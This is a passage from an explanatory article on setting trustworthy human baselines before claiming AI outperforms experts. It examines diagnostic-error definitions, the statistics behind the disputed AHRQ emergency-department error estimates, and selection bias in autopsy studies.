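# How to establish trustworthy human baselines before claiming that AI beats experts

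## What a human baseline is and what "AI beats experts" asserts

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a stated task, which researchers compare with an AI system's performance. For example, radiologists and a program judge the same set of X-rays, and someone counts how many each got right. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems against human abilities, calls for the people to work under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and access to outside tools.

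"AI beats experts" means that the system's score, A, minus the experts' score, H, is greater than zero. An error in H therefore changes the result as much as an equal error in A, in the opposite direction. Suppose a program gets 80% of cases right and doctors get 70%. If the test conditions lowered the doctors' score by twelve points compared with their ordinary work, their proper score is 82% and the program is two points behind. Ratios can change even more when the human score is low. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved up to 85% of cases from a leading medical journal, over four times the physicians' rate. If the physicians had scored twice as high, that multiple would have halved.

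The human score is often less reliable than the AI's, largely because of cost. A program can work through every case many times, but specialists are expensive and get tired, so studies use them sparingly. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) cite a published claim that an image classifier exceeded human performance, which was based on a single human annotator. They also found that for SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models had reportedly overtaken people, basic facts about the human scores were missing, including how many people took part. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about language tests in general. According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, rarely include any human comparison. Its own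 baseline has two people per task.

### The five parts of the claim

A claim such as "The program diagnoses pneumonia better than doctors" (an invented example) can't be tested as it stands, because it doesn't specify which experts, which cases, what working conditions, which answer counts as correct, or which score sums up the results. Changing any of these produces a different claim. A testable version might be: "Among 1,000 consecutive adults who came to an emergency department with a cough, the program labelled more patients correctly than the average emergency physician did. Both had only the chest X-ray and the admission note, and three chest radiologists used later scans to decide who had pneumonia."

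| Part | Change | What the claim then asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Chest radiologists replace emergency physicians | The program beats people who read such images for a living |
| Cases | 100 puzzling cases from a journal replace the consecutive patients | The program is better on rare, hard cases; an ordinary shift is another matter |
| Working conditions | The physicians may also examine the patient and order tests | The program, with only a file, beats doctors doing something close to their real job |
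| Correct answer | The diagnosis on the discharge papers replaces the radiologists' verdict | The program agrees more often with the hospital's own doctors |
| Score | The share of pneumonias found replaces the share of patients labelled correctly | The program misses fewer pneumonias, perhaps at the price of more false alarms |

Readers are the people who judge the cases and whose answers form the baseline. Calling them "experts" is imprecise. *SFBench* (2026), a test of whether proposed claims in materials science are feasible, reports that human specialists are often very accurate within a narrow topic but only moderately accurate outside it, while an AI system may perform more consistently across topics. The same system could then lose to specialists within their topic and beat them in a neighboring subfield. Many studies don't choose a specialty at all. In *From Human-Level AI Tales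 to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that AI researchers tend to use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowd workers, and that "human-level" means something different for each sample.

The meaning of "AI beats experts" also depends on the case mix, which is the make-up of the set of cases by disease, severity, difficulty and share of healthy people. Romero and colleagues cite language models that outperformed people on academic tests but did worse than people on more realistic tasks.

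Working conditions cover the information, time and help that participants have. Closed-book conditions bar them from using reference materials, and open-book conditions allow it. The help may now include AI, and two recent benchmarks set different rules for its use. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan and interpret research experiments, the human experts used the same AI model as the systems under test to write code, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. They also had 4 to 16 paid hours beforehand to read up on the field. The participants in *AppSci-Bench* could use an AI coding assistant, within a soft limit of four hours, and on most tasks the stronger of the two people outscored the AI agent. A win under the *TasteVal* rules shows that an AI system beat well-prepared human judgement. It would be harder to show that AI beats people who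 already have an AI assistant, as *AppSci-Bench* requires, but that comparison is perhaps closer to how such people now work.

The reference standard is the procedure that determines which answer counts as correct, such as a biopsy, an autopsy, a period of follow-up, or a panel of experts. It can also be wrong, in which case a correct answer from the expert or the AI counts as an error.

The choice of human score can account for most of the measured difference between people and machines. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, five physicians answered a sample of 90 medical questions. They were right on 73.3% of the 30 questions that only one physician answered, and on 91.7% of the 60 that two physicians answered with adjudication (a procedure for reaching one verdict where the two disagreed). The language models' pooled answers were right on 94.4% of all 90. The models therefore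 seem to lead single physicians by 21 points but pairs by less than three. The two groups had different questions and 30 is a small number, so some of the gap between the physician scores may be luck. Still, anyone who quotes "physician accuracy" from this study needs to specify which physicians the figure covers and whether they answered alone or in pairs with adjudication.

*TasteVal* uses a still higher expert baseline, the best human attempt at each task. This is defensible, but the best of several attempts tends to rise with the number of people who try, and Burnell and colleagues warn that the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to estimate. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, researchers should justify any summary of human performance that is neither the mean nor the same measure used for the model. They should also report the number of participants,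 their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had.

### One thousand patients

The pneumonia claim needs numbers before anyone can see how much hangs on the score. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia and 900 do not, and that the results, again invented, come out like this:

| | 100 patients with pneumonia | 900 patients without | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
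| Doctors | find 80, miss 20 | clear 855, wrongly flag 45 | 935 |
| Program | finds 90, misses 10 | clears 810, wrongly flags 90 | 900 |

Prevalence is the share of the group that has the disease, here 100 / 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader correctly identifies, which is 80 / 100 = 80% for the doctors and 90 / 100 = 90% for the program. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader correctly clears, which is 855 / 900 = 95% for the doctors and 810 / 900 = 90% for the program. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the reader labels correctly, which is 93.5% for the doctors and 90% for the program.

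So the program's sensitivity is ten points higher and its accuracy three and a half points lower, because it finds ten more pneumonias but raises 45 more false alarms. Accuracy counts a missed pneumonia and a false alarm equally, though few patients would consider them equally bad. When a disease is uncommon, accuracy can also be high even if no cases are found. Here, a rule that declares everyone healthy would score 90%, the same as the program.

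If the test instead includes 500 people with pneumonia and 500 without, and both parties' sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the doctors get 400 + 475 = 875 right, or 87.5%. The program gets 450 + 450 = 900 right, still 90%, and is now ahead. At prevalence p, the doctors' accuracy is 0.80p + 0.95(1 − p) = 0.95 − 0.15p, while the program's stays at 0.90. The two are equal at a prevalence of one third, and the program leads above that. A researcher who enriches the sample with sick patients, which is sensible when the disease is rare, can therefore move the program from behind the doctors to ahead of them without either improving.

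Sensitivity can also mislead when it is reported alone. *Diagnostic Errors in Obstetric Morbidity and Mortality* (Krenitsky, Perez-Urbano and Goffman, 2024) describes a study of 91 pregnancy-related deaths in Mozambique that compared doctors' diagnoses with autopsies. The doctors identified every death from eclampsia, a seizure disorder of pregnancy, so their sensitivity was 100%. But autopsies confirmed only 33% of their eclampsia diagnoses. For infections around childbirth, their sensitivity was 17%.

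### Why diagnosis is a good test case

Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, lists studies of doctors' mistakes going back to 1949, when observers differed over 10–20% of chest X-rays from patients with suspected tuberculosis. Radiology is well suited to such studies because the images are kept and can be read again. The measured error rate depends heavily on how errors are counted. Brady cites an average of 3–5% in day-to-day practice and 30% in retrospective studies.

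Outside radiology, researchers measure diagnostic error by several rival methods, including autopsies, reviews of medical records, malpractice claims and surveys of patients and doctors. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) reviewed these methods to find a single national error rate and concluded that the research could not support one. *Framing diagnostic error* (Hunter, Singareddy and Mundt, 2024) puts the annual American total at 40,000 to 4 million cases, depending on the definition, and also quotes an estimate of 5.7% of emergency department visits. Few other fields have tried to measure the same experts in so many ways, or show so clearly how widely the results differ.

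Diagnosis also attracts some of the boldest claims for AI. Revell (2026) reports one in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. A Chinese news report from IT之家, *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), covers a medical journal paper claiming that AI already beats doctors at five basic tasks. The head of the American Medical Association objected that some of the studies behind that paper were only simulations, and *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that text-only cases handicap physicians. Both objections concern the test the doctors took, not the AI system's score on it.

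### Discrepancy, error and harm

The medical literature defines a mistake in several ways, and anyone who takes a baseline from it also adopts the definition behind that baseline. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes a patient with a cough, flu-like symptoms and a temperature of 37.9°C. Physician A diagnoses influenza. Two days later the fever has reached 38.9°C, and physician B orders a chest X-ray and diagnoses pneumonia.

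Because the diagnosis changed, this case is a diagnostic discrepancy, which is a difference between an earlier and a later diagnosis, whether or not anyone made a mistake. Suppose physician A examined the patient properly and found no sign of pneumonia. The patient may have had only influenza that day and developed pneumonia afterwards, or the pneumonia may already have been there but too faint to detect. Physician A did nothing wrong in either case. If the lungs were already crackling and physician A failed to notice, that was a diagnostic error, but the medical record would contain the same two entries.

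Hunter and colleagues distinguish between judging a diagnosis against the truth and judging it against what a doctor could reasonably have achieved with the information available. The definitions of diagnostic error that Zwaan and Singh compare divide roughly along this line. Under one, an error occurred if a different diagnosis was made before the correct one, as judged from later and better information. Read literally, this could include physician A missing an undetectable pneumonia. Another definition includes only missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence at hand, so physician A made no error under it. The National Academies define diagnostic error as a failure to explain a patient's health problem correctly and in good time, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. This definition depends more on what the patient ends up with than on the doctor's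 conduct.

Tests of AI systems commonly score answers against the final diagnosis. If the case file stops on day one and the answer key says "pneumonia", "influenza" is marked wrong whether a doctor or a program gives it, even if it was reasonable on the evidence in the file. A published error rate that counts only missed opportunities would not count that answer as a doctor's error. Comparing that rate with the program's test score would therefore judge the program against the final diagnosis but the doctors against what was reasonable at the time.

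Real studies can fall between the two. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026) covers 515 patients whom a Swiss emergency department admitted to internal medicine wards, and reports discrepancies in 52 of them (10.1%). The paper uses the word "discrepancy" because it implies no mistake. But the study counted an emergency diagnosis as correct if nobody could reasonably have identified the final one at that stage, so its total is somewhat closer to a count of errors. The reference standard was the discharge diagnosis, which the paper acknowledges nobody has validated as a gold standard.

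A diagnostic error does not always harm the patient. If physician A missed the crackling lungs but antibiotics on day three worked as well as they would have on day one, the physician made an error but the patient was unharmed. American federal guidance, reproduced in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), counts a "diagnostic safety event" whether or not it hurt the patient. Autopsy researchers grade missed diagnoses by consequence. They call a missed diagnosis that involved a main cause of death a major error, and reserve class I for major errors that probably also affected the patient's outcome. Counts of errors and of harmful errors can differ a good deal. Brady describes a Mayo Clinic study of 100 patients who died in intensive care, where autopsies showed that doctors had missed major diagnoses in 26. In 16 of those patients, knowing the diagnosis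 might have changed the treatment and prolonged the patient's life; in the other ten, it probably would not have changed the treatment.

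## Using a published error rate as the baseline: the emergency department dispute

Testing experts is expensive, and medical journals contain many error rates that researchers can use as a baseline instead. If doctors misdiagnose 5.7% of emergency patients and a program gets 4% of its test cases wrong, the program seems more accurate.

The 5.7% figure comes from a 744-page review for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government agency. Emergency physicians attacked the review as soon as it appeared in December 2022. The review shows most of its working, so anyone can trace the rate back to the patients it was based on.

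*Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022) drew on 279 studies. It estimated that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error, 2.0% lead to preventable harm from an error, and 0.2% lead to a death from one. It applied these rates to 130 million US visits a year to estimate about 7.4 million errors, 2.6 million harms and 250,000 deaths. But most of the 279 studies cover particular diseases. The overall rates are based on three studies from Spain, Switzerland and Canada, with 1,758 patients in total.

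### Where the 5.7% comes from

The review combined two rates: 4.1% for patients whom doctors sent home and 12.3% for patients whom they admitted to hospital.

The 4.1% comes from a university hospital in Tenerife, in Spain's Canary Islands, in 2004. Researchers took 250 patients who had made an unplanned return within 72 hours and, after each of them, the next patient who had not come back. Outside reviewers then compared each patient's first diagnosis with the final one. The two differed for 20% of those who returned and 4% of those who did not. Only 0.8% of the department's patients returned, so the rate for everyone sent home is

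0.008 × 20% + 0.992 × 4% ≈ 4.1%.

Nearly all of this comes from the 4%, or about ten people out of 250. The exact 95% interval for ten out of 250 runs from roughly 2% to 7%, wider than the 4.4% to 7.1% that the review gives for its combined rate. The doctors were also an unusual group to represent American emergency physicians. According to a critique in ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, residents and staff from outside emergency medicine saw nearly 90% of the patients. They ordered CT scans for about 2% of patients.

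The 12.3% comes from *Diagnostic error increases mortality and length of hospital stay in patients presenting* (Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues, 2019), which followed 755 patients from the emergency room of a Swiss university hospital to its internal medicine wards. Raters compared each patient's diagnosis on admission with the one at discharge. The two were identical for 436 patients. For another 190 the later diagnosis was only more precise, and for 36 it was a complication that nobody could have foreseen on admission. The remaining 93 patients, or 12.3%, had substantial discrepancies. In 25 of these cases the emergency diagnosis appeared on the discharge list but not at the top, and in 68 it did not appear at all, as when constipation turned out to be acute pancreatitis. The error rate is therefore 42% if any change counts, 12.3% if only substantial discrepancies count, and 9.0% if only emergency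 diagnoses missing from the discharge list count.

Hautz and colleagues wrote that they had investigated "discrepancies in diagnoses, not error", because finding errors would require a thorough review of how the doctors reached each diagnosis. Critics of the AHRQ review quote this disclaimer against it. The disclaimer weakens the review less than it appears to, because the Hautz paper has "diagnostic error" in its title and uses the broader definition, which judges a diagnosis by later information. Newman-Toker and colleagues had already argued that the discrepancies meet the National Academies' definition whether or not anyone was at fault. The wording of that definition gives them a reasonable argument. But under that definition the 12.3% is the share of diagnoses that changed, so it can't be used as the rate at which doctors make mistakes.

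Hautz and colleagues' second warning, that their results do not generalize to all emergency patients, is harder to answer. They studied only admissions to internal medicine, which took 894 of the 4,199 people hospitalized during the study, and they excluded acute injuries. The review applied their rate to admissions of every kind. The rate does look about right for internal medicine patients, because Ackfeld and colleagues, whose co-authors include Hautz, found 10.1% at another Swiss hospital. But they enrolled only 515 of 3,971 such admissions and could not tell how the others differed.

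The last step is the weighting. The review puts the share of US emergency visits that end in admission at 12.4%, which gives

0.876 × 4.1% + 0.124 × 12.3% ≈ 5.1%,

or about 6.6 million errors a year. To arrive at 5.7%, roughly one visit in five would have to end in admission. The difference is small beside the other uncertainties, but it shows that the combined rate depends on how many patients a department admits. Anyone who borrows it for a different department has to redo the sum.

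Newman-Toker and colleagues defended the 5.7% partly by pointing out that it lies within the range of error rates for single diseases. That range runs from 1.5% for heart attacks to 56% for spinal abscesses, so almost any figure would have fallen within it.

### One death in Ottawa

The estimate of 250,000 deaths comes from the Canadian study. In 2004, researchers enrolled patients from the areas of two Ottawa emergency departments that treat the more urgent cases. They telephoned the patients two weeks later and reviewed the records of those for whom something had gone wrong. Of 503 patients, ten suffered preventable harm from a diagnostic failure. One of the ten died of an aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, which doctors diagnosed late. One death in 503 patients is a rate of 0.2%, and 0.2% of 130 million is 260,000.

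An exact confidence interval shows how little one death can establish. Let p be the true death rate per visit. The lower limit is the rate at which one or more deaths among 503 patients would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)^503 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.005%.

The upper limit is the rate at which a study would see no more than one death only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^503 + 503p(1 − p)^502 = 0.025, so p ≈ 1.1%.

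Multiplying these limits by 130 million visits gives about 6,500 and 1.4 million deaths a year. The sample contained only one death, so a second would have doubled the national estimate and none would have made it zero.

The review gives this interval, calls it "implausibly wide", and replaces it with a "plausible range" of 0.1% to 0.4%, which is half to double the original estimate. The review chose this factor of two and argued that other evidence fitted within the range. The range is not a confidence interval, because no calculation on the Ottawa data produces it. The critique in ACEP Now accused the review of making up a statistic.

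Using outside evidence to narrow an interval is legitimate in principle, and the review team defended its estimate on that basis. *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, by Freeman, quotes the team's letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, which answered an article there by Kristen Panthagani, an emergency medicine resident at Yale. The team wrote that it had checked the 0.2% against several sources before applying it nationally. It said that two independent studies supported a rate of 0.2% to 0.3%, and that the share of deaths its estimate implied matched autopsy findings. Panthagani replied that 503 patients were too few to estimate a death rate, and that she had already addressed the other studies, briefly in her article and at length in a piece it linked to. She is right about the sample, so the estimate depends on the other evidence, and each piece of that evidence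 has a problem.

The review cites US Medicare data on people over 65 whom emergency doctors sent home with a non-life-threatening diagnosis. Within seven days, 0.12% of them had died, which the authors consider close to 0.2%. But this figure includes deaths from every cause, and misdiagnosis can explain only some of them. It also covers an age group that makes up only about a fifth of emergency visits, and younger patients die less often. The 0.12% is therefore closer to an upper limit on early deaths among people sent home than to a second measurement of deaths from misdiagnosis.

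The second piece is the Swiss study, in which 8 of the 93 patients with a discrepancy died in hospital (8.6%), against 25 of the other 662 (3.8%). If misdiagnosis caused the whole difference of 4.8 points, it would account for deaths in 0.048 × 0.123 × 0.124 ≈ 0.07% of all emergency visits, which is below the plausible range. The review reaches 0.19% to 0.29% by adding deaths among patients sent home, at a rate taken from the Spanish study. Hautz and colleagues cautioned that they had found an association and not a cause, since complicated illnesses may be both harder to diagnose and more often fatal.

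The bias can also run the other way. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (2025) reports that 15.7% of US Medicare patients with a potential diagnostic error died within 30 days, compared with 14.9% of those without one, a gap of 0.8 points rather than 4.8. Among patients with spontaneous bleeding inside the skull, those whose bleeding doctors had potentially missed at first died less often than the others (31.5% against 37.5%). This is presumably because mild cases are easier to miss and easier to survive, an effect that Newman-Toker and colleagues describe in their own review.

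The autopsy comparison starts from a Danish study, which found that 3.0% of patients die within 30 days of an emergency visit. If 0.2% of patients die of misdiagnosis, misdiagnosis accounts for 6.7% of those deaths. An earlier review of autopsies had estimated 8.4%, with an interval of 5.2% to 13.1%, but that figure covers all major errors, including those that made no difference to the patient's outcome. It is therefore not an estimate of deaths due to misdiagnosis.

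The critics' preferred figures are no more reliable, and nobody knows the true number of deaths to within a factor of ten. Studies that look for errors among patients who return to the same hospital found four deaths in 436,173 visits, equivalent to about 1,200 a year nationally. Newman-Toker and colleagues object that such studies miss anyone who died at home or went to another hospital, and the evidence supports them. The lead researcher of the Ottawa study later examined 13,495 visits to the same two departments, using return visits and other indirect signs. The rate of harm from diagnostic failures was 0.11%, compared with 2.0% in the earlier study, and the death rate was 0.0074%, compared with 0.20%. In Tenerife, if the sample was representative, 96% of the changed diagnoses belonged to patients who never came back. *Unexpected death within 72 hours of emergency department visit* cites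 earlier, intermediate estimates of 5 to 30 early deaths related to emergency care per 100,000 visits, or 6,500 to 39,000 a year.

### Which objections hold

ACEP's *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022), which nine other emergency medicine organizations signed, called the review's conclusions "misleading, incomplete, and erroneous". One of the most frequent complaints was that studies of foreign doctors with different training reveal little about American doctors. The review team had anticipated this and asked the researchers behind all three studies who the doctors were. Spain had no training pathway in emergency medicine at the time. In the Swiss study, 26 of the 33 senior physicians had specialized in emergency medicine, and in Ottawa all of them had training or certification in it, most through a program longer than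 the American one. The complaint is therefore a strong objection to the 5.7% error rate, which comes mostly from the Spanish study in Tenerife, but a weak one to the death estimate.

The differences between Ottawa and American patients are a bigger problem than the differences between their doctors. The study left out less urgent cases, and 134 of its 503 patients (27%) were admitted to hospital, more than twice the American share. A wrong diagnosis is more dangerous for sicker patients, which would push the death rate up. The review acknowledges this but notes that the study counted only harms that its reviewers were nearly certain were preventable, which would push the rate down. The data don't show which effect is larger. Review co-author Susan Peterson acknowledged to Advisory Board (2022) that the lack of American studies is "a huge gap in the literature".

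The objections that appeal to experience are weaker. ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023) quotes Jeremiah Schuur, a patient safety expert, who said the review's rate would mean that each emergency physician misses a diagnosis every shift, which was not what he had seen. But doctors rarely learn what happened to patients who did not return. Owais Durrani, an emergency physician in Houston, told Freeman that the review's figures would put emergency care among the country's top five causes of death, which he said was not the case. The ranking proves little either way, because when a doctor misses an aortic dissection, the official statistics still list a death from aortic dissection. Misdiagnosis could therefore be common without appearing as a category.

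Durrani also argued, more convincingly, that the job of an emergency department is to rule out life-threatening conditions, not to find the exact diagnosis. A doctor who excludes a heart attack and sends the patient on with "chest pain, cause unclear" may have done everything the job requires. A study that compares that entry with a later, exact diagnosis could still record a discrepancy.

The strongest objection is to the national totals. Jesse Pines, an emergency physician who served the review as a technical expert and peer reviewer, told the authors before publication that the totals had a "fatal flaw" and should come out. In *The AHRQ Diagnostic Errors Study* (2022), he argued that pooling studies from different countries, years and patient groups, each with its own definition of error, produces nothing meaningful. The authors disagreed and kept the totals. Mark Graber, another peer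 reviewer and a long-standing researcher on diagnostic error, told ACEP Now that they had been honest about which studies they used and how. They largely were, which is why outsiders could find the single death so quickly, but that openness does not make the totals usable.

### Checking a total against the death count

Anyone can check an extrapolated total against an actual count, and the review's own benchmark fails this check. If 3.0% of 130 million emergency visits were followed by death within 30 days, there would be 3.9 million such deaths a year. But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted only about 2.84 million deaths from all causes in 2018, the year of the review's data on admissions. Double counting may explain part of the excess, since a person who visits twice in the last month of life adds two visits but only one death. Danish patients may also differ from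 American ones. Whatever the reason, dividing 260,000 by 3.9 million makes the share of deaths due to misdiagnosis look too small.

The 260,000 deaths are 9% of the real count of all deaths in the country, which includes people who never visited an emergency department. If half of the people who died had made an emergency visit in their last 30 days, misdiagnosis would account for 18% of their deaths, well above the autopsy interval of 5.2% to 13.1%. For the share to fall to 13.1%, about 70% of everyone who died would need to have made such a visit.

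The same test supports the review's claim that the exact interval is implausibly wide at the top, because 1.4 million deaths would be half of all American deaths. The test does not rule out the bottom end of 6,500 deaths, but the plausible range cut off both ends.

A reader can also scale a total down to a single site. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician accuses AHRQ of deeply flawed analysis in patient safety research* describes one physician's objection that a department with 25,000 visits a year would have 50 deaths from misdiagnosis, or about one a week, which he considered far too many. His disbelief is no more evidence than Schuur's, but a hospital could check a figure of this size by matching its patient list to death records.

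### Rates from other settings

Error rates from elsewhere in medicine vary just as widely, and comparing the studies' denominators, definitions and methods shows why. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021) had pairs of general practitioners read the records of consultations at 21 English practices. In *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care*, Auerbach, Lee and colleagues (2024) had pairs of clinicians read records from 29 US hospitals.

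| Setting | Denominator | What counted | How researchers found it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, Tenerife | Patients sent home (500 sampled) | First and final diagnosis differ | Record review, weighted for return visits | 4.1% |
| Emergency room, Bern | 755 admissions to internal medicine | Substantial change by discharge | Raters compared the two diagnoses | 12.3% |
| Emergency departments, Ottawa | 503 high-acuity patients | Preventable harm from a diagnostic failure | Telephone follow-up, then record review | 2.0% |
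| The same Ottawa departments, later | 13,495 visits | Harm from a diagnostic failure | Return visits and other indirect signs | 0.11% |
| English general practice | 2,057 consultations | Missed diagnostic opportunity, at least possible | Two doctors read each record | 4.3% |
| US hospitals | 2,428 patients who died or went to intensive care | Missed or delayed diagnosis | Two clinicians read each record | 23.0% |

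The hospital rate is more than five times the general practice rate, but we can infer almost nothing from this about which doctors diagnose better, because the studies sampled different patients. Auerbach and colleagues selected patients for whom something had gone badly wrong, while Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues drew ordinary consultations at random, many of which offer little to miss. Newman-Toker and colleagues took some comfort from a rate of 6.3% in US primary care because it is close to their 5.7%. Those two rates also have different patients in the denominator, so their closeness could easily be a coincidence.

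Record review also depends on the reviewers' judgement. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026), two reviewers independently agreed on an error in 18 of 347 patients, but after discussion that number rose to 50. The error rate is therefore 5% or 14%, depending on which stage a reader quotes.

### What to ask of a borrowed rate

A researcher who wants to borrow a rate should look up the original studies, since a review's summary can hide the details that matter, and answer these questions:

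- Who made the diagnoses, and are they the experts named in the claim?
- Which patients are in the denominator, and whom did the researchers leave out before they began counting?
- What had to happen for a diagnosis to count as wrong?
- How would an error have come to light, and how many could have stayed hidden?
- How many *errors* does the rate rest on, as opposed to how many patients?
- If someone has multiplied the rate up to a national total, does the total fit within known counts?

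A rate that passes those checks fairly describes how those doctors did with those patients, but it can't be compared with an AI system's score on test cases, mainly because the mix of cases differs. According to the review, emergency doctors initially miss 1.5% of heart attacks and 56% of spinal abscesses. On a test with 50 patients of each kind, doctors who performed at those rates would miss about 29 of the 100. A program that missed 15 would make about half as many errors as the doctors, yet its 15% miss rate would be almost three times the published 5.7%. An easy test would have the opposite effect and make the program look better than it is compared with doctors.

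Undetected errors also distort the comparison. In practice, a diagnosis counts as correct unless something shows it was wrong, so a patient who goes home with the wrong diagnosis and recovers usually counts as a success for the doctors. Every answer on a test is checked against a key. The tasks also differ. Emergency doctors choose what to ask, examine and order, and they may leave the diagnosis open. A program taking a typical written test receives findings that someone has already gathered and selected, and it has to name a disease.

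Researchers can get the missing error rate only by having doctors answer the same cases as the program. A published rate can still help them plan that study. If the doctors are likely to get about 5% of cases wrong, 200 cases will produce about ten errors, no more than in Tenerife, so the researchers will need more cases or harder ones.

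## What autopsies show about missed diagnoses, and which patients they leave out

An autopsy can answer questions that doctors could not answer while the patient was alive. A pathologist inspects the organs, examines tissue under a microscope, and may find a clot in the lungs or a tumor that nobody suspected. In the emergency department studies, an error could stay hidden if the patient never came back, but an autopsy can reveal an error even when everyone was satisfied with the diagnosis. Shojania and Burton (2004), in *The Persistent Value of the Autopsy*, estimate that autopsies fail to establish the cause of death in less than 5% of adults.

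*The autopsy is not dead* puts the US autopsy rate at less than 5% of hospital deaths, down from 40–60% in the 1970s. The patients examined are also an unusual group, because they died, somebody wanted an examination, and usually the family agreed to it. If doctors mostly ask for an autopsy when a death puzzles them, the error rate will be higher in autopsied patients than in all patients who died.

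Pathologists also make mistakes, and even a few errors can distort the results when a disease is uncommon. Saracci's *Is necropsy a valid monitor of clinical diagnosis performance?* (a necropsy is an autopsy) gives an example in which 200 of 2,000 people who died had lung cancer. Doctors had diagnosed 180 of the 200, a sensitivity of 90%. If pathologists wrongly attributed 2% of the other 1,800 deaths to lung cancer, they would add 36 false cases. Doctors had also diagnosed lung cancer in only two of those, so their sensitivity would appear to be 182/236, or 77%. Nobody knows how realistic the 2% is. AHRQ's *Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure* found only one small study of how often pathologists err or disagree.

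### Fifty-three series of autopsies

The most thorough attempt to correct for how patients are selected for autopsy is a 2003 review by Shojania, Burton and two colleagues. They looked at more than 200 studies and kept 53 series of autopsies carried out between 1959 and 1999. Each series had to consist of consecutive or randomly sampled autopsies.

The median rate was 23.5% for major errors, in which doctors missed a main cause of death, and 9.0% for class I errors, which may also have deprived the patient of a chance of survival. Rates in individual series ranged from 4.1% to 49.8% for major errors and from 0% to 20.7% for class I errors. *The Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure* (Shojania, Burton and McDonald, 2002), the full government report behind the review, lists all the series. The lowest major-error rate comes from emergency patients in Massachusetts, and the highest from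 people in Northern Ireland who died during surgery or within 30 days of it.

The researchers counted a missed diagnosis as class I if detecting it "might" have helped the patient leave hospital alive, so the 9.0% is not the share of patients who died because of a misdiagnosis. Shojania and Burton also caution that their "errors" include difficult cases that a good doctor could have missed, so these figures are more precisely rates of diagnostic discrepancy.

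The team then used a logistic regression to estimate how the error rate depends on the year, the country, the case mix and the share of deaths that pathologists examined. That share is their measure of selection. As Shojania (2004), in *Autopsy Revelation*, explains, a hospital that examines everyone selects nobody, while one that examines very few may be choosing its most puzzling cases. For a US hospital in 2000, the model gives these estimates:

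| Share of deaths examined | Major errors | Class I errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, roughly the national average | 24.4% | 6.7% |
| 100%, an extrapolation | 8.4% | 4.1% |

An earlier version of the model, which AHRQ published in 2002, shows how the adjustment works. Each ten-point rise in the autopsy rate went with a 12% relative decrease in major errors, which in a logistic regression applies to the odds. Going from 5% to 100% takes 9.5 such steps. The earlier version started from a major error rate of 22.8%, or odds of 0.228 / 0.772 = 0.295. Then

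0.295 × 0.88^9.5 ≈ 0.088,

and odds of 0.088 correspond to a rate of about 8%, the figure in the report.

When pathologists examine only 5% of patients who die instead of all of them, the major error rate is almost three times as high, but the class I rate is only 1.6 times as high. Subtracting class I errors from major errors leaves those that made no difference to the outcome, which rise from 4.3% to 17.7% of cases, while class I errors rise by 2.6 points. One possible reason is that doctors request autopsies for patients who were too ill to save and whose disease they never identified. Those autopsies would reveal many major errors but few class I errors. A doctor who missed a treatable disease may have been confident in the wrong diagnosis and seen no need for an autopsy.

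This explanation is plausible, but the data are too limited to confirm it. Only 26 of the series reported both kinds of error, so the subtraction is rough. In the 2002 version, the link between autopsy rates and class I errors could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.18), and revising the model lowered the estimated class I error rate at a 5% autopsy rate from 7.9% to 6.7%. Selection may affect both kinds of error about equally, but there may be too few class I errors to show the effect.

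### Extending the rate to every death

Suppose that 1,000 people die in a US hospital and pathologists examine 50 of them. At a rate of 24.4%, they find about 12 major errors. Applying that rate to all 1,000 deaths overestimates the total at 244, almost three times the adjusted estimate of 84. For class I errors, the same extrapolation gives 67 instead of 41.

The hospital has still found only 12 of its 84 major errors. The other 72 are among the 950 people nobody examined.

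The selection of patients for autopsy can also reverse the apparent trend in missed diagnoses. At one Boston hospital, autopsies found class I errors in 8% of cases in 1960, 12% in 1970 and 11% in 1980, so diagnosis appeared to get slightly worse. But the autopsy rate fell from 75% to 38% over the same period. Saracci recalculated the figures assuming that doctors had missed nothing in the patients without autopsies, and got error rates of 6%, 8.5% and 4.2% of all deaths. That assumption is too generous to the doctors, but the recalculation shows that we can't tell from the raw figures whether diagnosis was improving. After adjusting for autopsy rates, the 2003 review found that class I errors fell by about a third per decade and major errors by about a fifth.

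### Missed cases that nobody finds

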